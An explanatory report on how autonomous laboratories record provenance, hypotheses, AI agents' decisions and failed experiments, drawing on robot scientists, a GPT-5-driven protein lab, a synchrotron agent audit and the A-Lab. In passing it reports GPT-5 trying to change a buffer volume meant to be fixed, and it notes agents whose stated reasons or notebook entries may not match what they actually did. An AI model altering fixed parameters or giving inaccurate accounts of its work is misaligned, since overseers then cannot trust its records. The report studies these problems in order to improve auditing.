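A hash chain shows whether the data have changed, but not where they came from. To show their origin, an instrument can use a secret key to calculate a signature for each file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The signature is most useful if the instrument adds it before the file reaches the computer that analyses it, because otherwise someone could swap the data before they are signed. Signing methods can become less secure over time, so a laboratory that keeps its records for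 decades may have to sign them again with newer methods.

### When the first entry is false

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when it was logged. If the robot delivers 70 microlitres and reports 100, the chain will preserve the 100. If someone puts the wrong plate into the instrument, the instrument will sign a genuine curve of the wrong sample. A person can also enter an invented experiment in a hash chain, and the outside copy will prove only that the fabricated record existed by a certain date. *Autonomous Research Agents* says of provenance in general that a record does not by itself guarantee that the recorded steps are the ones that were run.

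A second source of evidence, such as a balance, can help check the robot's report. If the robot reports adding 100 microlitres of the oxidant solution, and the solution is about as dense as water, the plate should be about 100 milligrams heavier. A gain of only 70 milligrams contradicts the report, whatever the state of the log. This works best if the balance sends its reading directly to the record. If the reading passes through the robot's software, the same fault or person could falsify both the report and the reading.

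A laboratory that has kept some of lot 7 can later test it for the contaminant that the supplier announced. A retained sample can provide information that nobody thought to record, but only if its label is right, its storage conditions are known, and the measurements left something to keep. A well of dye holds only 150 microlitres, which a few tests could use up.

Samples also change in storage. Statt and colleagues start from a strict assumption under which a year in a freezer counts as a process that may change the material. A faded dye, for example, cannot be used to confirm the original yield. A reference sample of known composition, kept in the same freezer, gives some idea of how much storage has changed the other samples. If a retained sample does not match the log, the log may be false, or someone may have switched the tubes.

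## How are hypotheses and decisions recorded?

A laboratory's reasons for running an experiment belong in the decision record, because an execution record can show only what was done, such as a robot adding 100 microlitres of oxidant, and a retained sample can only help confirm it. The form of those reasons depends on what made the choice. Some laboratories have stored their reasoning as logical statements. An optimiser chooses using numbers that anyone with the same data and settings can recalculate. An AI agent usually gives its reasons as text.

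### Adam and formal logic

Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues built to study baker's yeast, recorded its hypotheses and their tests in formal logic. According to *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, the work used a logical model of yeast with 1,200 genes to look for the genes behind orphan enzymes, whose reactions biochemists know but whose genes they have not identified.

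In a simplified example, the model states that enzyme E makes compound M, that yeast needs M to grow, and that only one gene codes for E. The hypothesis is that this gene is G. If so, yeast without G should grow poorly, and should recover when it gets M in its food. The facts, hypothesis and prediction are all written in the same logical language, so a program can repeat the deduction years later. If the yeast without G grows normally, at least one of the statements is false. The record lists two possible explanations, that the hypothesis is wrong or that a second gene also codes for E.

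### Nine predictions from Eve

King later developed a second robot scientist, Eve, for drug discovery. Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced an updated version in September 2026. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes this version, which combines logic with language models, as a closed-loop laboratory for yeast research.

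*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes software that forms hypotheses by searching about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns, such as a group of mutants that are unusually sensitive to lithium. It then looks for a link between the pattern and the level of an amino acid in the cells. The lithium-sensitive mutants tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that feeding yeast arginine might protect it from lithium. The search produced 1,933 hypotheses of this type.

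Language models then turn a hypothesis into an experiment. One drafts several versions of a plan, another picks the best, and a third converts it into a file that the robots can use. A database stores every query to the models and every reply, along with the hypothesis in logical form. That form has a fixed meaning: a certain intervention will lead to a certain observation, and leaving out the intervention will not. The database therefore contains a prediction that the results can contradict:

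| Compound added | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Effect specific to the compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change | No |
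| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change | No |

Three predictions had the right direction, three had the wrong one, and three experiments showed no clear change. But each hypothesis also includes an earlier step, in which adding the compound raises its level inside the cell. Only the arginine and caffeine experiment matched both parts. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, as predicted, but glutamate levels inside the cells did not clearly rise. A notebook entry might have listed this as a success, whereas the logical record shows that the proposed mechanism still lacks support.

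The eighth hypothesis, on aminoadipate, came from analysing an earlier experiment. The paper's text attributes that experiment to the third hypothesis, on formic acid, but a table and a figure caption attribute it to the fourth, on acetic acid. The text must be right, because the analysis used yeast treated with formic acid. If each new hypothesis were stored with a link to the data that prompted it, readers could check its source directly.

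Brunnsåker and colleagues list the manual steps by type. People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates, carried files between unconnected machines, and reviewed each plan for safety. To investigate one odd result, an auditor would also need a dated entry for each step, since a plate carried by hand across the room may have warmed up or sat too long.

### Recomputing a choice

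A choice made by Bayesian optimisation needs no written reason because the scores behind it can be recalculated. In the dye experiment, recalculating should confirm that recipe B had the better of the two scores. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or the software did not apply its selection rule.

In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tried this on a system that combines an agent with fixed rules. The microscope presses a fine tip onto a ceramic and applies a voltage to measure how its electrical polarisation switches. The agent's one broad instruction was to find out how the pattern of polarised regions affects switching. It wrote code that turned an image of the surface into maps of relevant features, such as distance from a boundary between regions. For each measurement,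 the agent chose a map and a strategy, such as "lowest value", but could not choose the exact location.

An algorithm chose the location by multiplying three numbers for every pixel: how well the pixel suits the strategy, how reliable a measurement there would be, and a penalty for being close to an earlier site. For example, pixel A might score 0.9 for suitability and 0.5 for reliability, while pixel B scores 0.8 and 1. If both are far from earlier sites, the products are 0.45 and 0.8, so the microscope goes to B. A pixel the microscope has already measured keeps only 5 per cent of its suitability.

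Slautin and colleagues rewrote this algorithm and ran it on the saved maps. Their version chose the exact pixel recorded for 11 of the 13 measurements. They do not explain the other two, which may be due to ties, since several pixels can share the highest score and two versions of a program may break the tie differently. A tie-breaking rule takes one line to record, and without it an auditor cannot tell a harmless tie from a fault.

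The recalculation also shows which inputs affected the experiment. When the team left out the reliability map, 10 of the 13 locations changed.

The agent's part of the work was much harder to repeat. In a separate test, the team gave it the same image and task four times. It produced a map of closeness to boundaries every time, but the average correlation between those maps was only 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between the combined maps of all features, before the correction for reliability, was 0.02. Asking the agent again would therefore not recover the map that guided the original experiment. The team could repeat the selection only because the system had saved the map and the code the agent wrote to make it.

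### GPT-5's laboratory notebook

In the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment, an AI agent designed whole plates of reactions and wrote about them in a notebook. The experiment aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract from broken-up cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that after six rounds the cost of a test protein had fallen to $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method.

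GPT-5's notebook entries covered its analysis, trends, surprising results and new hypotheses. Some led people to change the experiment. In early entries, GPT-5 criticised the scatter between repeats of the same reaction, which exceeded 40 per cent. People then diluted some stock solutions and replaced others, and the typical scatter fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5 also suggested so many new ingredients in its entries that the team asked it to rank them.

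| Stage | What people changed |
|---|---|
| First round | Stock solutions |
| Before the third and fourth rounds | The list of ingredients, adding GPT-5's suggestions that were on sale |
| Fourth round | The DNA template and the cell extract; access to the internet, a computer and analysis software; the preprint with the best published method; more data about each run |
| Sixth round | The way of scoring designs |

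Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when most of these changes were made together. Michael Jewett, who led the work behind the earlier record, said it was difficult to know how much his group's paper had helped GPT-5 (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). Even a perfect log of the human changes would show only that several things changed at once. To answer the question, someone would have to repeat the round with one change at a time.

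Before it had the preprint, GPT-5 suggested replacing some costly ingredients with simpler, cheaper precursors, which turned out to be central to Jewett's method. The dated notebook entries are good evidence that it did not copy this idea from the preprint.

The notebook is less useful for finding faults in the designs. Software checked every plate for valid volumes and layout before the robots ran it, but people later found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates. Buntz reports that in one case GPT-5 tried to change a buffer volume that was meant to be fixed. In the other, a mistake in its unit-conversion code left only glucose and ribose in the reactions. Such a mistake is easier to find in the code or the plate file than in the notebook, because an agent that hasn't detected the bug will describe the intended experiment.

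### A complete transcript from a synchrotron

The most detailed study of such records so far comes from a synchrotron, an accelerator that supplies intense X-rays to many experimental stations, or beamlines. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) describes three sessions at a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory, totaling more than 50 active hours. The samples were films of nanoparticles, mostly rods, and the aim was to map how the rods were packed.

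One scientist directed the work. A lead agent turned the scientist's requests into tasks for four specialist agents, which operated the beamline, analysed the X-ray patterns, set up the optimiser that chose the next location, and plotted the results. The system kept all 4,794 messages between the participants. It also recorded the edits the agents made to program files with their editing tools, including the old text, new text, time and author.

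After the sessions, a language model audited the transcripts. It labelled the purpose of each message without seeing who had sent it. Two separate passes then listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. If only one pass found an item, two of three further checks had to confirm it. The model then linked decisions to the ideas and evidence behind them, edits to the decisions they carried out, and findings to the edits that produced them. Two of three checks also had to confirm each link.

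One of these chains began when the scientist noticed that a pattern seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent agreed and asked the analysis agent to compare the pattern with neighbouring ones. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, so the agent estimated the peak's position from a plot and wrote a second script that located it. The optimiser later used that peak to find the edge of an unusual region. A conventional record might contain only the final script and the map, without the scientist's remark or the failed attempt.

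The audit found 1,633 decisions, about half of which (44 to 52 per cent, depending on the session) drew on somebody else's idea or evidence. The scientist made 557 of the decisions, and the audit linked 226 of those to a change in the code. The first edit typically came three or four minutes after the decision.

### Who made and caught the errors

The audit found 392 corrections and traced most of them to the participant who had introduced the error.

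| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Introduced by a specialist agent | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| No message that introduced the error | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Caught by the lead agent | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Caught by a specialist agent | 29 | 82 | 48 |
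| Two or more participants involved | 61% | 68% | 59% |

The last row counts everyone who introduced, caught or fixed the error. This matters for accountability because a record of only one agent's work would often show only part of what happened. Between 32 and 41 per cent of the corrections just put right a mistaken statement, such as a wrong diagnosis, and needed no other fix.

The lead agent introduced the most errors, but it also sent about 70 per cent of the messages, so the table doesn't show that it was unusually error-prone. In the second session it had a much smaller working memory, and the software condensed its earlier conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Specialist agents caught 59 per cent of its errors in that session, often when it made wrong statements about their programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest the smaller memory as a possible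 reason. If they are right, recording each agent's settings and when it lost part of its history would help explain later mistakes.

The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist caught 57 errors, many by noticing that something in the plots made no physical sense, but fixed only one of them.

The study's worked example is an error in the third session. The optimiser's minimum step between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent had confirmed that setting. But the scientist saw on the live plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The agent responsible for the optimiser found that its program was not applying the setting properly and corrected it.

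Anyone who checked the setting would have found the right number, because the fault was visible only in the positions where the beamline had taken measurements. A simple program could have caught it too. If every multiple of 0.01 were equally likely, one coordinate in five would fall on the coarser grid by chance, and the probability of ten in a row doing so would be 1 in 5¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

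### How far the raters agreed

An audit like this depends on judgement, since one reader may call a message an idea and another may call it a decision. Luthra and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two people labelled the purpose of 60 messages and agreed on 57 per cent of them. Their kappa was 0.47, which implies that they would have agreed on about 19 per cent by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate.

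The audit's own pairs of raters agreed much more closely, with a kappa of at least 0.86, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because both raters were the same language model with differently worded instructions. The comparison with the people is more informative. The audit agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.44 and 0.48. The paper identifies the two people only as ET and GL, which match the initials of two of its authors, so they were probably not outsiders.

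The chains matter more than the labels because they are used to assign responsibility. A person who accepted a chain only if every link and name was right confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains but only 8 of 13 decision chains. Two models from another company confirmed 79 to 94 per cent. When the team counted only chains that both models accepted, 58 to 70 per cent of corrections still involved several participants. The overall pattern therefore seems reliable, but blaming a particular participant for a particular error would require reading the messages themselves.

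Luthra and colleagues caution that the results come from three sessions with one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform. A more cautious or less experienced scientist might have caught a very different share of the errors. The audit also counts only corrections, so it misses errors that nobody noticed. Even with more sessions, it could not measure what proportion of all errors the team caught.

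### Transcripts and summaries

The messages from the three sessions came to about 6.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At roughly four characters per token, this is about 26 megabytes of text, which is easy to store but far too long for a person to read. The obvious alternative is a structured summary of each decision.

Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI*, described a system in October that suits this approach. QUANTA measures how electricity flows through materials at low temperatures and in magnetic fields. An agent decides what to measure next, and separate, fixed software checks the proposal against safety limits and runs it. The system records the decisions, actions and results. One of its decisions, about how much current to use at a temperature of 2 kelvin, would fit in a short table:

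| Part of the summary | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the measurement use a smaller current? |
| Options | 0.5 or 1 milliampere |
| Evidence | At 0.5 milliampere, the signal was 6.81 times the noise |
| Criterion | At least 10 times the noise |
| Decision | Keep 1 milliampere |
| Check | Repeat the reading at 1 milliampere to see whether it had changed |

A reader can understand this table in seconds, and a program could search thousands like it for every decision that depended on the same criterion. Summaries can also record doubt. QUANTA investigated an unusual voltage in one magnetic material through four successive questions and concluded that it could not distinguish an electronic cause from a heating effect. A summary with a field for unresolved explanations would keep readers from later mistaking this inconclusive result for a discovery.

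The weakness of a summary is that someone or something has to decide what goes into it. A summary of the synchrotron's third session might have stated that the minimum step was 0.01 millimetres and that the lead agent had confirmed it, which would have made the error harder to suspect. Summaries also tend to leave out who first made a mistaken statement and who challenged it. Luthra and colleagues cite *The more you automate, the less you see* for the related finding that auditors detect failures better with full traces and code than with finished papers.

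The two forms work well together if each summary links to the messages behind it. The scanning-probe system comes close. For every decision, it saved the agent's chosen action, stated understanding, open questions and reasoning next to the exact text the agent had received. An auditor can read the short version first and then check it against that text.

### Linking a claim to its evidence

Decision records explain why a laboratory ran an experiment, but readers usually start from a claim in a report. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each important claim as a separate record with its own identifier. The record points to the evidence and, where possible, to the exact value used. A person or program then checks the claim and adds a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted". If the verdict later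 changes, the old claim and verdict stay in the log.

In one example, an agent reports a 4.2 percentage point improvement in accuracy when the experiment's log shows a smaller gain. In an ordinary log of an agent's calls, the claim and the logged result may be thousands of entries apart. With a claim-evidence link, a program can compare the two and flag the mismatch.

A support link differs from the derivation links in PROV. A sentence may derive from an earlier draft, which derives from a still earlier one, even though the data support none of them. Yin and colleagues therefore want derivation and support to be recorded separately. Their paper proposes this but doesn't test it. The proposal requires a record of what the checker examined and concluded, but the checker doesn't have to be perfect.

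The reported sizes of the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment show why this would be useful. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 unique reactions. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 unique compositions, but their figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008. The 480 plates had room for 78 compositions each, or 37,440 in total, which may be the source of OpenAI's figure. These could all be correct counts of slightly different things, such as planned reactions, completed reactions and reactions with usable data. Linking each number to a list of wells would show what it counts.

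### Predictions registered in advance

A claim can match its evidence and still mislead if someone chose the claim after seeing the data. Suppose the dye laboratory changes an ingredient that has no effect and compares 20 properties of the product, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one property appears to change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A report that mentions only that property, as though the laboratory had set out to test it alone, will look convincing.

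The usual protection is to register the hypothesis before the experiment. For the dye, the laboratory might predict that three parts of oxidant will give an average yield at least 5 points higher than two parts, with six wells for each ratio, and fix the peak boundaries in the same entry. It can deposit a hash of the entry elsewhere to prove that the text existed by the date of deposit. It may still change the plan if it records the change in a new dated entry.

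In a closed loop, the software has to produce each proposal before the robots can run it, so hypotheses should be easy to record in advance. A proposal such as "try this recipe next" contains no prediction that could turn out false, but the laboratory could also register the optimiser's predictions. If its model predicts a yield of 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the entry can include both numbers. Assuming normally distributed errors, about 68 of 100 yields should fall within one standard deviation of their predicted values. If only 40 do, the model was overconfident, and the scores it used to choose experiments were unreliable.

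Eve's logical records come close to advance registration, since the system derives the direction of each effect and chooses a control before the experiment. Its aminoadipate hypothesis also followed the right order, as it came from exploring old data and Eve then tested it in a new experiment. The ninth hypothesis, on proline and formic acid, is less straightforward because Eve checked it against existing results. This is still a fair test because the hypothesis came from other data, but a reader can know that only if the record includes the hypothesis's source as well as its date.

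Records should also show when each threshold was set. QUANTA's agent set its own requirement that the signal be at least 10 times the noise. The test was fair if the agent did this before the reading of 6.81. If it had chosen the threshold after the reading, it could have picked 5 and let the same current pass.

### Are an agent's stated reasons its real ones?

Even a reason dated before the experiment may not be what caused the choice. Luthra and colleagues point out that their transcripts show observable events, not the agents' internal reasoning. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to describe how the model reached its decision. An explanation written after the experiment is even less reliable, because the model then has access to the outcome.

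Much of what an agent writes can be checked against saved data. The scanning-probe agent stopped after 13 measurements and repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that little was new about the latest sites. The system's novelty measure had indeed fallen from 0.41 for the first three sites to 0.12 for the last three, and anyone with the saved files can recalculate both numbers.

An auditor can also check whether a stated aim was achievable. The same agent tried three times to find a place with low polarisation far from any boundary. Slautin and colleagues later searched the whole map and found no such place in the image. The agent's stated reason may have been its actual reason for making those measurements, but they could not have achieved its aim.

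Testing whether a reason affected a decision is harder, but saved decisions allow an experiment on the agent itself. Slautin and colleagues suggest replaying archived evidence with parts removed, which doesn't require the microscope. To test whether novelty made the agent stop, for example, someone could delete the novelty figures from the text it received and ask it ten times what to do next. Novelty probably mattered if the agent usually carried on, but probably wasn't the deciding reason if it still stopped every time. This test requires the exact original text and access to the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn by the time a dispute arises.

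The notebook listed cost as the reason for GPT-5's suggestion of cheaper ingredients. A price list can confirm that the original ingredients were expensive, but not whether the idea came from considering cost or from similar recipes in the model's training data. The laboratory could still test whether the cheaper ingredients worked, and several of the best recipes contained them.

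## What happens to the record of failed experiments?

Most failed experiments are never published. Alexander Norquist, a chemist at Haverford College, said that a paper describing five new compounds could be based on a hundred reactions, of which readers see only five. An autonomous laboratory can automatically record the other 95, but those records are of limited use unless they include how each reaction failed.

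### Four kinds of failure

People use the word "failure" for four different things. A machine may not complete the run, as when a robot drops a plate. A fault, such as an air bubble in the detector, may invalidate the measurement. An experiment may run properly but miss its target. Or the results may refute the hypothesis the laboratory was testing.

Suppose the dye laboratory wants a yield of at least 50 per cent, and predicts that warming the wells from 20°C to 40°C will raise the yield. It starts ten runs:

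| Run | Temperature | What happened | Recorded yield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20°C | Normal run | 56% | Met target |
| 2 | 40°C | Robot dropped the plate | None | Run not completed |
| 3 | 20°C | Normal run | 52% | Met target |
| 4 | 40°C | Normal run | 41% | Missed target |
| 5 | 20°C | Air bubble in the detector | 3% | Invalid measurement |
| 6 | 40°C | Normal run | 43% | Missed target |
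| 7 | 20°C | Normal run | 54% | Met target |
| 8 | 40°C | Robot stopped at a blocked tip | None | Run not completed |
| 9 | 40°C | Normal run | 51% | Met target |
| 10 | 20°C | Normal run | 46% | Missed target |

Four runs met the target, but the success rate depends on which of the others the laboratory counts:

| Runs counted | Success rate | What the rate is good for |
|---|---|---|
| All runs started | 4 of 10 (40%) | Planning how many runs to book |
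| Completed runs | 4 of 8 (50%) | Little, because it treats a bubble as a bad recipe |
| Runs with a valid measurement | 4 of 7 (57%) | Judging the recipes |
| Successful runs only | 4 of 4 (100%) | Nothing |

The hypothesis needs a separate calculation because it is about a comparison between runs. The valid yields average 52 per cent at 20°C and 45 per cent at 40°C, so the prediction was wrong, even though one of the warm runs met the target. Counting the 3 per cent from run 5 as a valid yield would lower the average at 20°C to 42 per cent and make the prediction appear right.

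Leaving out incomplete runs is safe only if the recipe did not cause the fault. Both stoppages in the table happened at 40°C. That would occur by chance 22 per cent of the time, so it is only weak evidence that warming causes trouble, but anyone given just the seven valid runs would not have even that evidence. In solid-state chemistry the recipe often is the cause, so a robot's failure to handle a sample can also be information about the chemistry. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 1,035 reactions at the A-Lab and uses the label "physical failure" for samples that came out of the furnace as a liquid or something like clay, which the robots could not handle.

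### Success rates at the A-Lab

The dispute over the A-Lab's successes led to a corrected count of 36 compounds made in 17 days, or 63 per cent of the 57 targets. Szymanski and colleagues also report in the corrected paper that only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes tried in that time produced their target. The rate for targets is higher because the laboratory tried about six recipes for each and needed only one to work.

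The 63 per cent success rate counts the four inconclusive compounds as failures. The rate would be 68 per cent (36 of 53) without them, and 70 per cent if they counted as successes. The team also reaches 70 per cent (38 of 54) by adding two compounds that people made by hand and removing three targets whose calculated stability it had come to doubt. This last rate needs the most caution, because the team began to doubt those calculations after the attempts had failed, and removing failures can only raise the rate.

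A rate also needs a clear definition of success. Xu and colleagues recommend that each study state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

### Why 17 compounds did not form

Szymanski and colleagues also looked for the reason behind each of the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not obtain:

| Reason | Targets | Evidence against the predicted stability? |
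|---|---|---|
| A slow step in the reaction | 11 | No; more time or heat might have worked |
| An ingredient evaporated | 1 | No; the mixture no longer had the right proportions |
| The sample melted and formed a glass | 1 | No; the atoms did not settle into a crystal |
| The calculation was probably wrong | 3 | Yes |
| The calculation already favoured other compounds | 1 | No; the failure was expected |

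Marking all 17 as "failed" would make the predictions look much worse than they were. The three doubtful calculations are the most informative cases, because a failed synthesis can reveal an error in the database used to choose the target. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, produced LaMnO₃ instead. According to the database of calculated energies, LaMnO₃ should be highly unstable, yet chemists have often made it. If its calculated energy is too high, correcting that value would make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ the unstable compound.

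Most of these diagnoses still need testing. The two compounds that people made by hand support the diagnosis of a slow reaction, although one of them, Mg₃NiO₄, is disputed.

The A-Lab also used failures while the campaign was running. Its software recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and what each one formed. An early recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed two intermediate compounds so stable that the final step would release only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom. The software chose ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which left 77 millielectronvolts per atom for the final step, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds, so the other six depended on learning from earlier attempts.

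The software also used these records to skip recipes. If a new recipe would form intermediates that the software had already seen, it inferred the rest of the reaction instead of running the experiment. This removed up to 80 per cent of the possible experiments for some targets. If the software misidentified the powder from one failed run, it could rule out good recipes without testing them. An outsider would need the X-ray data from the failed runs to check for this. Szymanski and colleagues say that the paper's supplement contains all their data, but they describe its diffraction file as containing the refined data from the successful syntheses.

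### The dark reactions

The best-known study of failed experiments predates most autonomous laboratories. In 2016, Norquist and two Haverford colleagues, the chemist Joshua Schrier and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, collected nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work in Norquist's laboratory. Many were "dark reactions", failures the group had never published. Most of the work aimed to grow crystals that combine vanadium, selenium and oxygen with an organic component.

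The team described each reaction using nearly 300 properties and trained a program to predict which recipes would give crystals. The team then tried new combinations of ingredients. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the program's recipes worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the researchers' own.

That comparison is between a program and people, so it doesn't show how much the failed experiments contributed. The researchers had also learned from many of the same failures when they ran the experiments. To measure the contribution, the team would have needed to train a second program without the failures. Still, a program can hardly learn to separate good recipes from bad ones if it is trained only on good ones.

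The team then turned the program's predictions into a flowchart that people could read, which suggested three new hypotheses. One was that reactions with certain organic components need vanadium in a particular oxidation state, meaning its atoms have lost a particular number of electrons.

### A discovery in the humidity readings

Norquist and Schrier were later part of a team that analysed old records of robotic crystallisation (Nega, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Using automated serendipity to discover how trace water promotes and inhibits lead*). The records covered 8,470 attempts to grow crystals of lead iodide perovskites over 20 months. The team found that the proportion of attempts that gave crystals varied with the humidity of the surrounding air.

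The analysis had to include the failures because a success rate cannot be calculated from successes alone. Suppose a robot does 200 runs on dry days and 100 on humid days, and 40 runs in each group produce crystals. If only the successes were recorded, humidity would seem to make no difference, but the success rate is 20 per cent on dry days and 40 per cent on humid ones.

It also needed humidity readings that were not part of any recipe. The robot did not set the humidity, so a record of only the planned conditions would have listed the same recipe with different results and no reason for the difference. Nobody could have reliably reconstructed the readings afterwards, because heating and ventilation make a laboratory's air different from the air at the nearest weather station. The project used the experiment-recording system ESCALATE, which had captured far more than the recipes.

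The old records could not prove that water was responsible. Humid days tend to come in the same season, so a batch of solvent used that summer might have caused the pattern instead. Nega and colleagues therefore ran 1,296 further experiments in which the robot deliberately added small amounts of water. Water helped two of the compounds to crystallise and hindered two others. Pooling the results for all four could have partly or wholly hidden these effects, so the record of which compound was in each vial mattered as much as the humidity record.

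Schrier (2021), in *Automating Discovery*, calls this method "automated serendipity", in which a statistical search suggests that a poorly controlled condition matters and the robot then changes that condition on purpose. Some laboratories now plan for humidity from the start. AutoBot, a system for making perovskite films, varies humidity along with heating temperature, heating time and the timing of a crystallising agent (Berkeley Lab, 2025).

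Failures are hard to interpret without successes for comparison. In a microscope archive, Kalinin and colleagues looked at the hours before 131 aborted operations and found that changes to the controls generally became less frequent as the abort approached. This decline could be a warning sign, but it might also appear in sessions that ended well, because operators make most of their adjustments early in a session. The team says that it would need to compare aborted and successful sessions.

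### Repairs at night

Scientific American reports that the graduate student who repairs the A-Lab remotely at night gets an email and a Slack message, and can check the laboratory's cameras from bed. Szymanski and colleagues report an average hardware exception rate of about 3.9 per cent across all stations over a year and a half of operation. If each station has that chance of a fault and a sample visits three stations, about 11 per cent of samples meet at least one fault.

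*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs the laboratory. When a task needs a person, for example to free a robot arm, the software sends a request, which the operator acknowledges after solving the problem. The acknowledgement shows that somebody dealt with the fault, but an auditor would also need to know which samples were affected, how long they waited, what the person moved or restarted, and whether the samples went on to the next step.

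The waiting time alone can change a result. Walters and colleagues left each of their ingredients in an open container for 48 hours to see how it reacted with air, and lithium hydroxide monohydrate gained 28.5 per cent in weight. If a jam left this powder in an open vial for eight hours, and it gained weight at the same average rate, it would become almost 5 per cent heavier. That is far more than the A-Lab's weighing error, which is within 0.2 per cent. If the jam wasn't recorded, a chemist might blame the recipe for a poor result.

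Repairs also affect the success rate. If a student throws away a spilled sample and its entry disappears, the laboratory appears more successful than it was. AlabOS guards against this by keeping a sample's position history after the sample leaves the laboratory. If the student rescues the run instead, it may count as a success for the recipe, but it shouldn't count as a run that the laboratory completed unattended.

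### What reaches publication

Walters and colleagues write that the published literature on making materials overwhelmingly reports successful routes, leaves out negative trials and rarely preserves logs of how people handled the samples. Nobody seems to have counted how often papers from autonomous laboratories report their failed runs, and individual papers differ widely in how much they disclose. *ARChemist* (2022) describes five runs of a robotic crystallisation, one of which failed because a robot arm misplaced a vial while moving it to the scale. The A-Lab paper goes further, naming every target the lab missed and plotting the outcome of every recipe.

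There also seems to be no general rule requiring authors to publish failures. Many funders and publishers promote the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These principles cover how to share data well, but not which runs to share. A catalogue of crystal structures has no natural place for a failed synthesis, since there is no new crystal to enter.

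*The Precursor Genome* shows what a fuller publication can look like. Its 46 ingredients can form 1,035 different pairs, and the dataset includes every one, so nobody could leave out the disappointing combinations. The A-Lab heated each pair for only an hour, partly to capture reactions that were slow or did not happen. Each entry has one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completely reacted | The target formed and no ingredients remained |
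| Partially reacted | The target formed, but some ingredients remained |
| Transformed | An ingredient changed, but the target did not form |
| Unreacted | Only the original ingredients were present |
| Physical failure | The robots could not handle the heated sample |

The raw X-ray patterns, the temperatures measured during heating and the reviewers' quality scores are also public, so readers can check a finding that a pair did not react.

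### Objections to keeping and sharing failures

Storage is a minor problem for some laboratories and a serious one for others. Each A-Lab scan has about 9,000 readings, so the 1,351 scans in the dataset contain about 12 million readings and would take up about 120 megabytes at ten bytes per reading. The drug company Recursion, which photographs cells, has more than 50 petabytes of data, about 400 million times as much. A laboratory like that could reasonably keep a short entry for every failed well and the full images for only a sample.

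Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016) reports that the Haverford team had to transcribe its failed reactions from unpublished notes. The A-Lab records weights and temperatures automatically, but human experts still reviewed all 1,950 candidate analyses of the X-ray patterns, which would take about 160 hours at an assumed five minutes each. This seems modest for a reference dataset, but few teams would spend that long on failures they do not expect anyone to use.

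Commercial secrecy is a harder objection to answer. Recursion's data are proprietary, and a list of failed compounds could save a competitor money and reveal what the company is working on. That is a good reason to withhold the details but not to delete them, because the company's own staff may need them to trace an error. A company could also publish the number of runs in each category without naming any compounds, so readers could calculate the success rates.

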